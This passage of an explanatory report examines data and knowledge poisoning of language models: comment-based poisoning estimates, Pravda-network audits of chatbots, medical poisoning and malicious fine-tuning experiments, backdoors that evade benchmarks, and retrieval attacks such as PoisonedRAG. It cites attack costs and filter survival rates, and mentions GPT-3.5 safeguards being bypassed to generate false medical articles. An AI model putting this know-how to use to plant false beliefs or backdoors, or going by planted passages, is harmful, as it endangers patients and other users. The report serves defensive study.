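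For the first, they scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. To avoid posting on real sites, they replaced existing comments in the archived copies with poisoned questions and answers averaging about 38 words. The software that reduces a web page to plain text kept 71.9% of the poisoned text.

Filtering removed far more. The researchers used the public filters from Dolma 3. Rules on matters such as length and repetition let through 28.8% of the pages, a check for English passed 40.4% of those, and a quality score passed 47.1% of what was left. Together, that is 5.5%. The filters were judging the whole page and had little to say about the poison itself, since pages with their original comments survived at a similar rate, 7.2%. The full calculation is:

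0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would need about 190,000 attempts to get 250 poisoned documents into the training set. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million attempts and consider this feasible with automated posting.

The 190,000 figure can make the attack look harder or easier than it is. It counts every page the attacker tries, but 96.6% of those have no comments, so the attacker would post only about 6,300 comments. However, the estimate also assumes the attacker can post on every page that shows comments. In the researchers' breakdown of comment platforms, only about 23% of such pages accepted comments without an account. If account requirements kept automated posters out, the chance of success would fall to about 0.03% and the number of attempts would rise to roughly 820,000.

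Comments are also short. The 250 documents in the gibberish experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, while a 38-word comment has about 50, so 250 comments would contain about 3% as much poisoned text. Nobody has shown that so little text can plant a backdoor. If success depends on the volume of text, the attacker would need more than 30 times as many comments.

The simulation also leaves out moderators and spam blockers, because the researchers replaced comments that were already on the page. The pages were already in Common Crawl, so the estimate assumes that the crawler would return after the attacker had posted. Commercial providers use private filters, which may be stricter or looser than Dolma 3's.

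Some developers now use a language model to paraphrase web pages before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested how much poison survives paraphrasing. Gibberish survived in 1.2% of documents, and the trigger for a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers survived in 6.7%. A claim that one brand was better than another survived in 65.3%, because a good paraphrase preserves meaning. Poisoning through comments is therefore better suited to planting a belief than to planting a backdoor that relies on an odd string of characters.

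Advertisements fail as a way to get text into training data, although anyone can pay to put them on thousands of sites. A site normally leaves an empty slot in the page, which the visitor's browser fills by running a script, and Common Crawl saves the page without running scripts. Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots on archived pages. They also loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser. Most of the advertisements then appeared, but in separate frames whose contents aren't part of the page's text, and none of the text that did appear in the page came from an advertiser.

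### Did the model learn it or look it up?

A chatbot that can search the web may repeat a false claim that was not in its training data, in which case its weights need no repair.

To an outside observer, a link to a page containing the false claim suggests that the chatbot found it through web search rather than learned it in training. So does a claim about an event later than the model's training data. The best test is to turn off web search and ask again, because an error that persists must come from the model itself. Public reports of "poisoned" chatbots often omit this test.

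### The Pravda network

The largest known attempt to influence chatbots through public text is the Pravda network, a group of websites that publish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. VIGINUM, a French government agency, exposed it in February 2024. The network published over 3.6 million articles that year, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on training a multilingual model. People read very few of them, so many researchers think the articles are meant for crawlers and search engines, a tactic they call "LLM grooming".

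In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots on false claims from the Pravda network. Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives* reports that the chatbots repeated the claims in 33.55% of cases, debunked them in 48.22% and gave no real answer in the rest. Seven of the ten cited Pravda articles as sources, according to PCtipp's *KI fällt auf Moskaus Fake-News-Lawine rein*, which suggests that they found the articles through live search.

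Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, disputed NewsGuard's finding. They objected that NewsGuard had not published its full set of questions, had chosen obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and had counted some answers that flagged the claim as disinformation. In their own test, they asked ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 each of 13 questions four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 supported the false claim and 34 mentioned a Pravda site, usually with some warning.

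All 34 mentions came in response to narrow questions about details that mainstream news had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues attributed them to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little, so a search returns whatever is available. They argue that if grooming had worked, Pravda sites would have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions.

The pattern fits live search, but it is weaker evidence against manipulation. Someone who floods the web with propaganda would expect it to work best on subjects nobody else is writing about, and poisoned training data might also have its clearest effect there. Riddle Russia also argues that the two sets of findings are compatible, and Alyukov and colleagues accept that someone can create a data void deliberately. Their study also does not separate what the chatbots learned in training from what they found through search,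 because, according to its appendix, every chatbot had web search and determined when to use it.

Later audits have not settled the matter. Pplware's *Desinformação pró-Rússia “engana” chatbots de IA* describes a second NewsGuard test, from January 2026. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* covers a test by the German broadcaster NDR. The newest audit, the Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large.

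| Audit | What the researchers asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | False claims from the Pravda network | Chatbots repeated the claim in 33.55% of cases |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | Ten narrow claims and three widely debunked ones | 5% of answers supported the claim; 8% mentioned a Pravda site |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | Five false claims from the network | Chatbots repeated the claim as true in half of cases |
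| NDR, 2026 | 30 queries | Two answers cited a Pravda site |
| GDI, October 2026 | Contested or false claims with little or no mainstream coverage | About 70% of answers repeated the claim, with or without a warning |

These percentages depend heavily on which questions are asked and what counts as repeating a claim. GDI deliberately chose subjects in data voids. Of the answers that repeated a claim, Mistral stated it as fact in 48% and Claude in 28%. That is about 34% of all Mistral's answers to these questions and 20% of Claude's, well below the headline figure of 70%.

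GDI's account also shows that search influenced the answers. One question concerned a Russian claim, only weeks old, to have captured a Ukrainian village. Claude attributed the claim to Russian state media and added that it had found no independent confirmation. Mistral's eight answers to the same question ranged from finding no evidence for the claim to stating it as fact. If Mistral had learned the claim in training, its answers would probably have been more consistent.

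A chatbot's answer can also depend on the language of the question. Journalists at France 24 asked Microsoft's Copilot about a false story that a Danish student had died in an attack in Ukraine. Pplware reports that Copilot rejected the story in English and French but confirmed it in Finnish, Danish and Slovene. Search results may be poorer in smaller languages, or the model may be less capable in them.

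Blocking known propaganda sites may not be enough. When GDI excluded 191 sites from Claude's searches, the number of answers for which the searches returned such sites fell from 30 of 34 to one. Claude agreed with the false claim in 10 answers in one condition and 13 in the other, too few to show a difference. Other websites may have carried the same claims, or Claude may have accepted the premise of the question.

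### What has reached the archives

*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the US think tank the Atlantic Council, provides the best evidence about training data. Common Crawl held 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. That is many more than the 250 documents in the experiment, but those all taught the model the same response to the same trigger, while these articles cover all kinds of subjects. They are also a tiny part of Common Crawl's archive, which gathers about 2 billion pages in each monthly crawl.

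A developer may also filter the articles out. DFRLab tried to test whether a model had learned them, but it used Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its material. The researchers used a version without post-training, which continues whatever text it receives. Leading commercial providers rarely offer such versions of their newest models.

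DFRLab tried older propaganda instead, giving Llama the opening sentence of a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. The model produced the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. Another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, had nearly 10,000 pages in the archive, but DFRLab could not get Llama to reproduce any of them. Common Crawl had saved empty pages from a group of pro-Chinese sites because their articles, like advertisements, load through scripts.

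DFRLab's evidence shows that at least one piece of state propaganda reached the weights of Llama, a major open model, which can recite the article when prompted with its first sentence. This is narrower than DFRLab's conclusion that training data "has already been compromised". The evidence does not show that a chatbot built on Llama would assert the article's claim to someone who asked about Ukraine, or that RT published the article to influence a language model.

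In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi found millions of documents from "Pravda" domains in Common Crawl, but not all of them came from the Pravda network. Almost 880,000 were for 2020, and the network did not start until 2022. "Pravda" means "truth" in several Slavic languages, and ordinary newspapers use the name. Brandizzi classed only about 2.68% of the documents as hardcore propaganda.

Propaganda may also enter training data through a trusted site. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* counted 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. A filter that blocks the network's domains would not catch a Wikipedia article that repeats its claims. TildeOpen's developers block those domains, and in March 2026 they knew of no earlier model whose developers had filtered out Russian state propaganda in this way. Commercial providers may filter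 it out without announcing it.

### Protesters and paid persuasion

In 2026, people who object to AI companies' use of their work began organising to spoil the data those companies collect. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group that started in January and had 46,000 followers by August. Its members post absurd falsehoods, hoping AI companies will collect them. Their best-known success was getting the AI summary in the search engine DuckDuckGo to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June 2026.

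The details AdNews reports fit live search better than training, although it writes that the model "absorbed" the story. The false answer appeared in a search summary, concerned a date only ten weeks before the article, and was gone by the time AdNews reported it. Training a new model usually takes far longer than that. Reddit has taken no action against the group because it considers the posts obvious satire, but the search summary presented them as news.

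Paid campaigns use similar methods. *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?*, in the Columbia Journalism Review, describes a website that posed as an American research institute and published more than half a million words in nine days, apparently to supply chatbots with pro-Israel arguments. The article recounts reporting by the *Guardian* and a researcher at the Quincy Institute, a US think tank. The researcher found that an advertising firm had built the site and that the Israeli government had paid the firm nearly a million dollars through subcontracts. The article warns that such material becomes training data, but gives no evidence that this site's text did.

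### Would anyone notice?

None of these cases is a confirmed poisoning of a leading commercial model's training data. In cases where the evidence suggests a cause, it mostly suggests live search. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues likewise knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset.

Sceptics take this as a sign that the attack is hard to carry out. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* points out that companies filter and review their data long before training a model on it. DFRLab's results support the sceptics, because thousands of Doppelgänger pages left no trace that it could find and success seemed to depend partly on chance. Alyukov and colleagues write that the people running Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

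A well-made backdoor would be hard to notice. TechRadar's example is a medical assistant that gives excellent advice except under one condition. In the laboratory, the poisoned agents scored as well as clean ones on standard tests and almost never misbehaved without the trigger.

The lack of confirmed cases is therefore more reassuring for some types of attack than for others. Suppose investigators would detect a particular kind of poisoning with probability d if it were present. If they look and find nothing, the odds that it is present fall to (1 − d) times what they were before. For a widespread political falsehood that journalists test repeatedly, d might be 0.9, and finding nothing would cut the odds to a tenth. For a backdoor with a secret trigger, d might be 0.01, and finding nothing would barely change the odds. Both values are illustrative. Finding nothing is also no evidence that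 such a backdoor exists, because a clean model would give the same result.

The public audits also mostly test general-purpose chatbots on questions about the news. TechRadar notes that the models behind hospital, bank and government systems often learn from narrower datasets and go through fewer security checks. Testing chatbots on topics such as the war in Ukraine would not reveal a false drug dose in one of those models.

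## What does poisoned training do to advice in medicine and other high-stakes fields?

Researchers at New York University have come closest to testing the false drug dose in a laboratory. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on text that included false medical articles. Clinical reviewers then judged the models' writing without knowing which model had produced it. This experiment is the source of the widely repeated claim that poisoning 0.001% of the training data is enough to make a medical model harmful.

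### False articles in The Pile

The researchers used The Pile, a public collection of training text, and chose 60 medical topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. TechSpot, a technology news site, reports that these topics appear more than 14 million times in The Pile, in about 4.5% of its documents.

Alber and colleagues' supplement sorts the parts of The Pile by how easily an outsider could have inserted false text. The researchers class PubMed, the US government's library of medical papers and the source of most of the medical material, as stable. They class Common Crawl, GitHub and open forums as vulnerable. A blog post by Amplyfi, a software vendor, puts the vulnerable share of the medical concepts at 27.4%. That share excludes Wikipedia, which the researchers class as stable because volunteers police it, so it would be higher for an attacker who could time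 edits to Wikipedia's snapshots.

The researchers generated the false articles with GPT-3.5, using prompts that bypassed its safeguards. They produced about 50,000 articles per field, averaging 600 tokens, for less than $100. According to NYU Langone, the researchers' hospital, one fabricated study concerned the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia.

The researchers first trained seven models with 1.3 billion parameters on 31.4 billion tokens each. One model's training data was clean, and false articles made up 0.5% or 1% of the training text for the other six. They also trained models with 4 billion parameters on about 105 billion tokens and tried much smaller doses. As in the other pretraining experiments, they put the false articles directly into the training data.

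The researchers gave each model the opening of a sentence, such as the name of a condition followed by "treatment" or "risks", and let it continue. The reviewers read hundreds of the passages the models wrote. The models poisoned at 0.5% and 1% wrote harmful passages more often about the targeted topics and, TechSpot reports, about medical topics that the researchers had not targeted.

### How large was the rise?

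The smallest share of poisoned training data with a statistically significant effect was 0.001%, in a 4-billion-parameter model. Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation* quotes the finding that replacing a million of 100 billion tokens with vaccine misinformation "led to a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content". TechSpot reports that more than 7% of the model's answers then contained incorrect information. Neither article gives the rate for the clean model or specifies whether 4.8% is a relative increase or a rise in percentage points.

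The 4.8% increase is almost certainly in percentage points. A relative increase of 4.8% that ended at 7% would have started at about 6.7%, and the reviewers, who read hundreds of passages, would have needed more than 30,000 from each model to tell those two rates apart. If the two articles describe the same passages, between 2% and 3% of the clean model's passages were harmful, and poisoning roughly tripled that rate. More than 90% of the poisoned model's passages were still harmless.

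Poisoning that model took 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate. The researchers calculated that a similar attack on Meta's LLaMA 2, with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. This assumes the attacker must poison a fixed share of the data. The near-constant number of poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues found for backdoors may not apply here, because a larger collection also contains more true text about vaccines to contradict the false articles. The estimate also covers only the writing, and getting 40,000 articles past a provider's filters could cost far more.

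Alber and colleagues tried three common remedies on poisoned models: an instruction to follow the best medical evidence, passages retrieved from PubMed, and fine-tuning on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None significantly reduced the harmful content. This is weak evidence that the remedies don't work, because the retrieval test used only nine different abstracts, and the models had never learned to follow instructions, so they were unlikely to make good use of either the instruction or the abstracts. The researchers say that results could differ in models with that training. They had more success with a program that checks finished answers against a database of medical facts.

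### Why a false claim is different from a backdoor

A backdoor harms only the people whose questions contain the trigger. The false vaccine articles had no trigger, so the resulting model could mislead anyone who asked about vaccines. Zhang and colleagues found the same when they planted beliefs about 50 factual comparisons, such as which of two rivers is longer, and 50 product comparisons. The models leaned towards the planted answers even on questions that the poisoned documents had not contained.

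False claims are also harder than gibberish to filter out of training data. A document that teaches a model to produce gibberish contains gibberish, which a quality filter may catch. Zhang and colleagues expect documents that plant false beliefs to pass most filters because they are in ordinary English and lack the formatting debris that filters look for. Catching a false medical article would require a filter that could check its medical claims.

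The attacker gives up some secrecy in return, because anyone who asks about the right topic may see the false claim, though a small number of questions may not reveal it. If 7% of answers on a topic are harmful and each answer is independent, a hospital that asks ten questions has about an even chance of seeing no harmful answers. A clean model that gives harmful answers 2.5% of the time would produce at least one in about 22% of such tests, so a single harmful answer would not show that the model was poisoned.

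### Why medical exams miss it

According to TechSpot, the poisoned models scored about as well as the clean ones on five medical benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Part of the reason is that errors on a single topic may barely change the overall score. MedQA, which uses questions from medical licensing exams, has 1,273 questions in its test set. If ten of them concern the poisoned topic and the model now gets all ten wrong instead of right, its score falls by 0.8 percentage points. For a model that scores 80%, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 1,273), or about 1.1 points, so the fall would be hard to distinguish from chance variation.

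The format also matters, because on benchmarks the model chooses between answers that somebody else has written, while the reviewers judged passages that the model wrote itself. Models this small may also have known too little medicine to do much better than guessing, so poisoning could not have lowered their scores much. In that case, equal scores would be weak evidence about whether a benchmark could expose poisoning in a stronger model.

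Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, ran a better-controlled test on a stronger model, Qwen3.5-9B. They trained one copy on false statements about capital cities and another on true statements in the same format. On a general benchmark of 14,042 questions, the copy trained on false statements scored 4.4 points below the original model but only 0.3 points below the copy trained on true ones, a difference that could easily be chance. When they repeated the experiment with statements about the spleen, the drop was 8.0 points, and the two trained copies differed by only 0.2. Nearly all the damage came from the extra training, whether or not the statements were true, so a buyer could not have inferred from a falling score that the model had learned something false.

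### Poisoned fine-tuning

A hospital may also buy a model that someone else has fine-tuned for medicine. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who maliciously fine-tunes a model and passes it on. Clinical researchers often share models and build on each other's, according to *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, so a compromised model could plausibly spread this way.

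The researchers took 1,200 discharge notes from real intensive-care patients and summarised them with GPT-4. For each patient, they generated a normal and a harmful answer to each of three questions: whether to recommend a COVID-19 vaccine, what drugs to prescribe, and what tests to order. The harmful answers advised against the vaccine, prescribed a common painkiller with a blood thinner (a combination that raises the risk of bleeding), or ordered a long list of unnecessary scans. They fine-tuned models on data from 1,000 patients and tested them on the other 200.

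The table compares models fine-tuned only on normal answers with models fine-tuned only on harmful ones. Each pair of figures gives the share of test patients for whom the model made the recommendation, first after normal fine-tuning, then after poisoned fine-tuning.

| Model | Recommended the vaccine | Prescribed the dangerous combination | Ordered an MRI scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5% → 20.4% | 0.5% → 60.2% | 45.5% → 97.0% |
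| GPT-4 | 99.5% → 2.5% | 1.0% → 77.1% | 21.9% → 85.1% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 100% → 12.9% | 5.5% → 94.5% | 46.8% → 98.0% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 95.0% → 1.5% | 1.5% → 91.0% | 23.9% → 90.6% |

These effects are far larger than the one Alber and colleagues found, but the poisoned share was also far larger. When Yang and colleagues mixed harmful answers with normal ones, the effect grew with the harmful share, and for CT scans and X-rays it levelled off at about 75%. An outsider who slips a few examples into somebody else's dataset could not expect results like those in the table. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) also used high shares. They continued pretraining existing models on plausible falsehoods and flipped more than 55% of answers when 50% to 100% of the relevant text was false.

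A high share of a small dataset can still be a small number of examples. Half of Yang and colleagues' dataset is 500 patients, fewer than the 2,000 articles in the vaccine experiment. But 500 is far more than Souly and colleagues needed to plant a backdoor through fine-tuning. The difference is probably because every normal answer about the vaccine in the mixed datasets directly contradicted the harmful ones.

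The harmful models also wrote convincing reasons for their advice. Yang and colleagues found cases where a model recommended ibuprofen for patients with kidney disease and MRI scans for unconscious patients with pacemakers. A specialist would probably catch these errors, but a doctor working outside their field might accept the explanation.

Yang and colleagues conclude that poisoning had little or no effect on general medical ability. Their GPT-4o results mostly support this. The exception is the model poisoned against vaccines, which scored 69.9% on MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, while its normally fine-tuned counterpart scored 73.6%. That gap is more than three times its standard error, and all three normally fine-tuned models scored above 72%. A provider that had trained both versions could notice the gap, but a hospital with only the poisoned version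 would have nothing to compare its respectable score with.

Checking the recommendations directly is also hard, because untouched models already disagree. Before any attack, GPT-4 recommended the vaccine for every test patient, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 recommended it for only 8%. A hospital that saw the lower figure would have reason to reject the model but could not conclude that someone had tampered with it.

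### From a wrong fact to a wrong decision

A hospital might try to protect itself by asking the assistant directly about important facts. Tian and Rizoiu tested how well a model's answers to such questions predict the decisions that depend on the same facts. They trained eight models on false statements about capitals, such as "Berlin is the capital of France", with 1,000 statements for each country. Each model then played a guessing game with eight city cards. A simple program asked the model seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether the capital was among four of the cities, and picked a card by applying a fixed rule to the answers.

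When asked directly, the models with false training preferred the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of cases, but in the game their answers led to it in only 2.7% to 21.3%. That was 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more than for models with matching true training. Contradictory answers also often led the program to a city that was neither the true capital nor the false one. One 9-billion-parameter model, Gemma 2, chose the right card 88.1% of the time after true training and 61.7% after false training.

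With half as many false statements, the reverse also happened in two small models, which still preferred the true capital for some countries but shifted their choices for those countries towards the false one. Correcting the facts didn't always help. In one experiment, researchers retrained a single small model on the true capitals until it got at least 96% of direct questions right. It then chose the right card only 10.8% of the time, slightly worse than random, while a clean model with the same retraining did so 88.4% of the time. Most of the model's ability in the game survived when the original poisoning had added false statements beside the true ones instead of replacing them.

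The card-game results give a hospital reason to test an AI assistant on the whole task, although a card game is very different from a treatment plan and a physician's AI assistant does not decide by answering seven yes-or-no questions. An assistant that correctly states how kidney failure affects a drug could still suggest the wrong dose for a patient whose notes mention the condition only in passing.

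### Law, finance, defence and code

Outside medicine, the best evidence concerns computer code. Besides the *Sleeper Agents* experiment, *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) describes a dataset designed to teach a model to write vulnerable code only under a set condition. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, cites an attack that made code-search models return buggy or insecure programs. These attacks use hidden conditions, so they are more like backdoors than like poisoning with false medical claims.

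In finance, *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026) cites an experiment in which changing the labels on 10% of the training samples increased losses by more than 130%. The model was a small network that forecasts prices from past prices and does not read or write text, so the result is weak evidence about a language model that advises a bank. *TradeTrap* (2025), a study of trading agents, calls research on adversarial weaknesses in finance "limited" and says most of it has examined what a model writes in reply to a prompt rather than what an agent does with money.

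Researchers do not seem to have published any experiment that measures how poisoning a language model's training affects its legal or military advice. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) mentions a hypothetical attack in which someone adds misleading interpretations of court cases to a legal fine-tuning dataset.

The nearest evidence for government work comes from Tian and Rizoiu's second experiment, which used Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts falsely claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had taken legal action against 183 people over fire-related matters and had charged 24 of them over fires allegedly lit on purpose. Tian and Rizoiu trained versions of a Qwen3.5 model on the false posts, on corrected posts or on unrelated text, then asked each for summaries, opinions and public briefings. The models trained on the false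 posts asserted the arson claim in 15 of 36 answers, against 3 of 36 for corrected posts and 1 of 36 for unrelated text. The models trained on the false posts made the claim most often in public briefings, in seven of nine answers.

Only seven of those 15 answers gave the number 183. Others kept the story but changed the figure, so an official searching the briefings for 183 would have missed more than half of the errors. In a follow-up, the model still learned the false story from posts that gave the correct number, 24, but called the charges "arrests for arson". A legal assistant could plausibly make a similar mistake by citing a real case but misdescribing what the court decided.

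Warnings about poisoned legal, financial or military advice are therefore inferred from the medical results. It is reasonable to expect the same basic mechanism in those fields, since researchers have planted false beliefs in models about rivers, printers, capitals and bushfires as well as vaccines. But the medical results give no basis for applying a figure such as 4.8 points to another profession.

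### Are the models too small and too old?

The results of the vaccine experiment may not apply to commercial medical assistants, because nobody sells one like the model Alber and colleagues tested. That model had 4 billion parameters and no post-training, and it could only continue a sentence. A commercial assistant in 2026 is far larger, has had extensive post-training, and usually consults sources before it answers.

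The lack of post-training is the easier part of the objection to answer, because the beliefs Zhang and colleagues planted survived post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Further training on unrelated text may not remove a false belief either. In one of Tian and Rizoiu's experiments, a model answered 121 of 165 prompts with the false capital before such training and 146 afterwards.

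The evidence on whether larger models resist false training better is mixed. Tian and Rizoiu's largest model had 48 billion parameters, though it used only 3 billion at a time, and it preferred the false capital in 95.8% of direct questions. Larger models sometimes made better decisions despite the false training. Among three models from the same family, the increase in false choices fell from 14.4 points at 0.5 billion parameters to 3.1 points at 3 billion. But for Gemma 2, with 9 billion, the increase was 10.3 points. The brand preferences that Graf and colleagues planted also faded more in larger models, though all the models they tested were small.

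Yang and colleagues found that newer commercial models were not consistently safer than older ones. GPT-4o resisted the vaccine and drug attacks somewhat better than GPT-4 but recommended more unnecessary scans, and Llama 3.3 was more vulnerable than Llama 2. The experiment shows that commercial models, not just toy ones, can learn to give dangerous advice. But the attacker controlled the whole fine-tuning dataset, so the results don't show that a few thousand web pages could have the same effect.

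The objection therefore applies to the size of the effect but not to the mechanism. The rise of 4.8 points was measured in one small model, and the figure for a commercial assistant could be much lower or higher. Providers are in the best position to find out. Zhang and colleagues suggest that providers plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs, at several poisoning rates, and check which ones survive to the finished product. A provider could run the same test with a harmless false fact.

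## Can a sound model be misled by the documents and tools it consults?

A hospital could buy a model trained on clean data and still get a dangerous dose recommendation from it, because the model also draws on documents when it answers. Someone could change its answer by altering one of those documents, without touching the model itself. Researchers often call this knowledge poisoning.

### How a passage reaches the model

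Before anyone asks a question, the software splits the documents into short passages. In *Development of retrieval-augmented generation–based large language model for drug-induced liver injury*, Rao, Cholankeril and colleagues (2026) describe an assistant built on LiverTox, a reference work from the US National Institutes of Health. They split its 1,343 drug monographs into 8,759 segments, or six to seven per drug.

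A program called an encoder then turns each passage into a list of numbers, its embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The software stores these lists in an index. When a physician asks a question, an encoder converts that too, and the retriever gives every passage a score:

score(Q, T) = sim(f(Q), g(T))

Here Q is the question, T is the passage, f and g are the encoders (often the same one) that turn them into lists of numbers, and sim measures how closely the two lists match. The retriever picks the highest-scoring passages, often five. The software inserts them into the prompt along with the question, and the model writes its answer.

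This calculation does not measure whether a passage is true. A false statement about blood thinners in kidney failure is as relevant to the physician's question as a true one. The model may detect that a passage conflicts with its training, but hospitals use retrieval partly so that a new guideline can override what the model learned years ago.

### Getting retrieved and being believed

This line of research began with *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), which showed that a planted passage works only if the retriever selects it and it leads the model to the attacker's answer.

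Their main test used a database of 2,681,468 passages from Wikipedia and 100 factual questions. For each question, they chose a wrong answer and planted five passages supporting it. The simulated attacker could not read the database or query the retriever or the model. The table shows the results when the planted text met one or both conditions, with Google's PaLM 2 writing the answers.

| Planted text | Planted share of the retrieved passages | Questions that got the attacker's answer |
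|---|---|---|
| Matches the question but makes no false claim | 100% | 3% |
| Makes the false claim, with no extra effort to match | 48% | 69% |
| Does both | 96% | 97% |

On another set of questions, the false claim needed no help. The retriever selected 99% of those passages, and the attack worked every time.

The 97% figure comes from a set-up that favoured the attacker. The retriever took five passages and the researchers had planted five, so the model usually saw only planted passages. When the retriever took more than five, the model also saw genuine passages and the attack succeeded less often. The success rate also fell to between 52% and 72% against an agent that could search several times before answering. However, *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports effective attacks with only one planted text per question.

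An attacker also has to guess what subject people will ask about. The exact wording matters little, since rephrasing the questions only lowered the success rate in the main test from 97% to 87%. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that works without knowing the subject, on systems that retrieve medical images with their reports. Because chest X-rays look much alike, the researchers could imperceptibly alter 40 images to resemble large groups of others in the database. They then made small changes to the attached reports, such as making a finding less severe or a follow-up less urgent. The poisoned entries made up less than 1% of each database.

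Across five models, including GPT-5, this reduced performance by 8.78% on average. That average includes many questions for which the retriever never selected a poisoned entry. On yes-or-no questions about one set of X-rays, where guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100, GPT-5 scored 73.2 with clean retrieval, 61.3 with no retrieval, and 50.0 when the retriever selected a poisoned entry. This suggests that a bad reference can be worse than none, although the questions with poisoned entries may have been harder than the rest. The attack requires a sample of the database's contents, which the researchers say an attacker could extract by querying the system.

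### Compared with poisoning the training data

| | Planted document | Poisoned training data |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The right to edit or submit a document, or a web page that the assistant searches | Web text that a developer collects and keeps, or a role in later training |
| Amount used in experiments | One to five passages per question | From 250 documents for gibberish to about 500,000 for a harmful command |
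| Time until it works | As soon as the software indexes the document | When the provider releases a model trained on it, often months later |
| Who is exposed | Users of that document store or website | Every customer of the model |
| Removal | Delete the passage and update the index | Retrain the model, or train it further and hope the effect fades |

For a hospital that already has an assistant running, the document route is probably the more urgent concern. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* similarly calls hidden instructions in retrieved material "often more pressing than data poisoning" for deployed tools. The hospital can also respond more easily, because it can search its own documents and, if it keeps logs, find out which answers used the false passage. But deleting the passage doesn't reverse orders physicians have already signed or correct summaries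 the assistant has written into patients' records.

### Can a model recognise a falsified guideline?

In a February 2026 preprint, *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues tested whether models trust a real guideline excerpt over a falsified one. The researchers wrote 500 emergency and inpatient cases, and a physician checked them all. For each case, they copied a guideline excerpt and made one harmful or misleading change to the copy. They then presented both versions to 21 models in random order, as the output of two tools, and asked which was more trustworthy, for a total of 10,500 choices.

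The models chose the falsified excerpt 40.6% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so they did only slightly better than a coin toss. The type of change made a large difference:

| Change to the guideline | Models chose the falsified version |
|---|---|
| Drug warning removed | 61.7% |
| Allergy information removed | 54.9% |
| Contraindication removed | 54.9% |
| Dose altered | 54.2% |
| Instruction to the model added | 43.8% |
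| Invented citation added | 39.3% |
| Marked as an archived version | 11.9% |

A model that could not distinguish the two versions would choose the falsified one half the time, so the first four results are worse than chance. A guideline without its warnings may read as a clearer recommendation, but the researchers did not test that explanation.

The figures for individual changes also need confirming. The preprint's counts for all ten types of change add up to 12,002 choices, of which 46.8% were wrong, and neither number matches the overall result. It is therefore safer to conclude that the models were poor at spotting dangerous omissions than that they preferred them.

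The order of the excerpts mattered more than which model was choosing. Models picked the first excerpt 72.7% of the time. They chose the falsified one 63.3% of the time when it came first and 17.7% when it came second. Retrieval systems commonly put the best match first, and attackers write planted passages to match well. In two-thirds of the wrong choices, the model's explanation described the two excerpts as equivalent.

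Three models that reason at length before answering chose correctly 71.2% of the time on average, compared with 57.4% for the others. The best of them, DeepSeek Reasoner, reached 78.2% overall but fell below 50% on missing warnings and wrong doses.

A hospital assistant seldom has to pick one of two nearly identical excerpts, and it could report that they disagree. The models in this test had to choose and could not look anything up. A model that chose the wrong excerpt might still avoid giving harmful advice by noticing the patient's allergy in the case notes. However, the test was easier than real use in one respect, because an attacker who replaces the hospital's only copy of a guideline leaves the assistant with nothing to compare it with. The 40.6% therefore measures how badly models detect tampering, and is of little use for estimating how many patients would receive the wrong treatment.

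In *Learning When to Trust Medical Knowledge*, Zhang, Zeng and Xin (2026) gave a model medical exam questions together with passages that supported a particular wrong option, such as an excerpt from an outdated guideline. Accuracy fell from 85.7% to 33.3%. The researchers used only passages that three other models had judged subtly wrong, and they gave them directly to the model, so the result shows how persuasive such passages are once retrieved, not how often a retriever would select them.

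### Instructions hidden in the conversation

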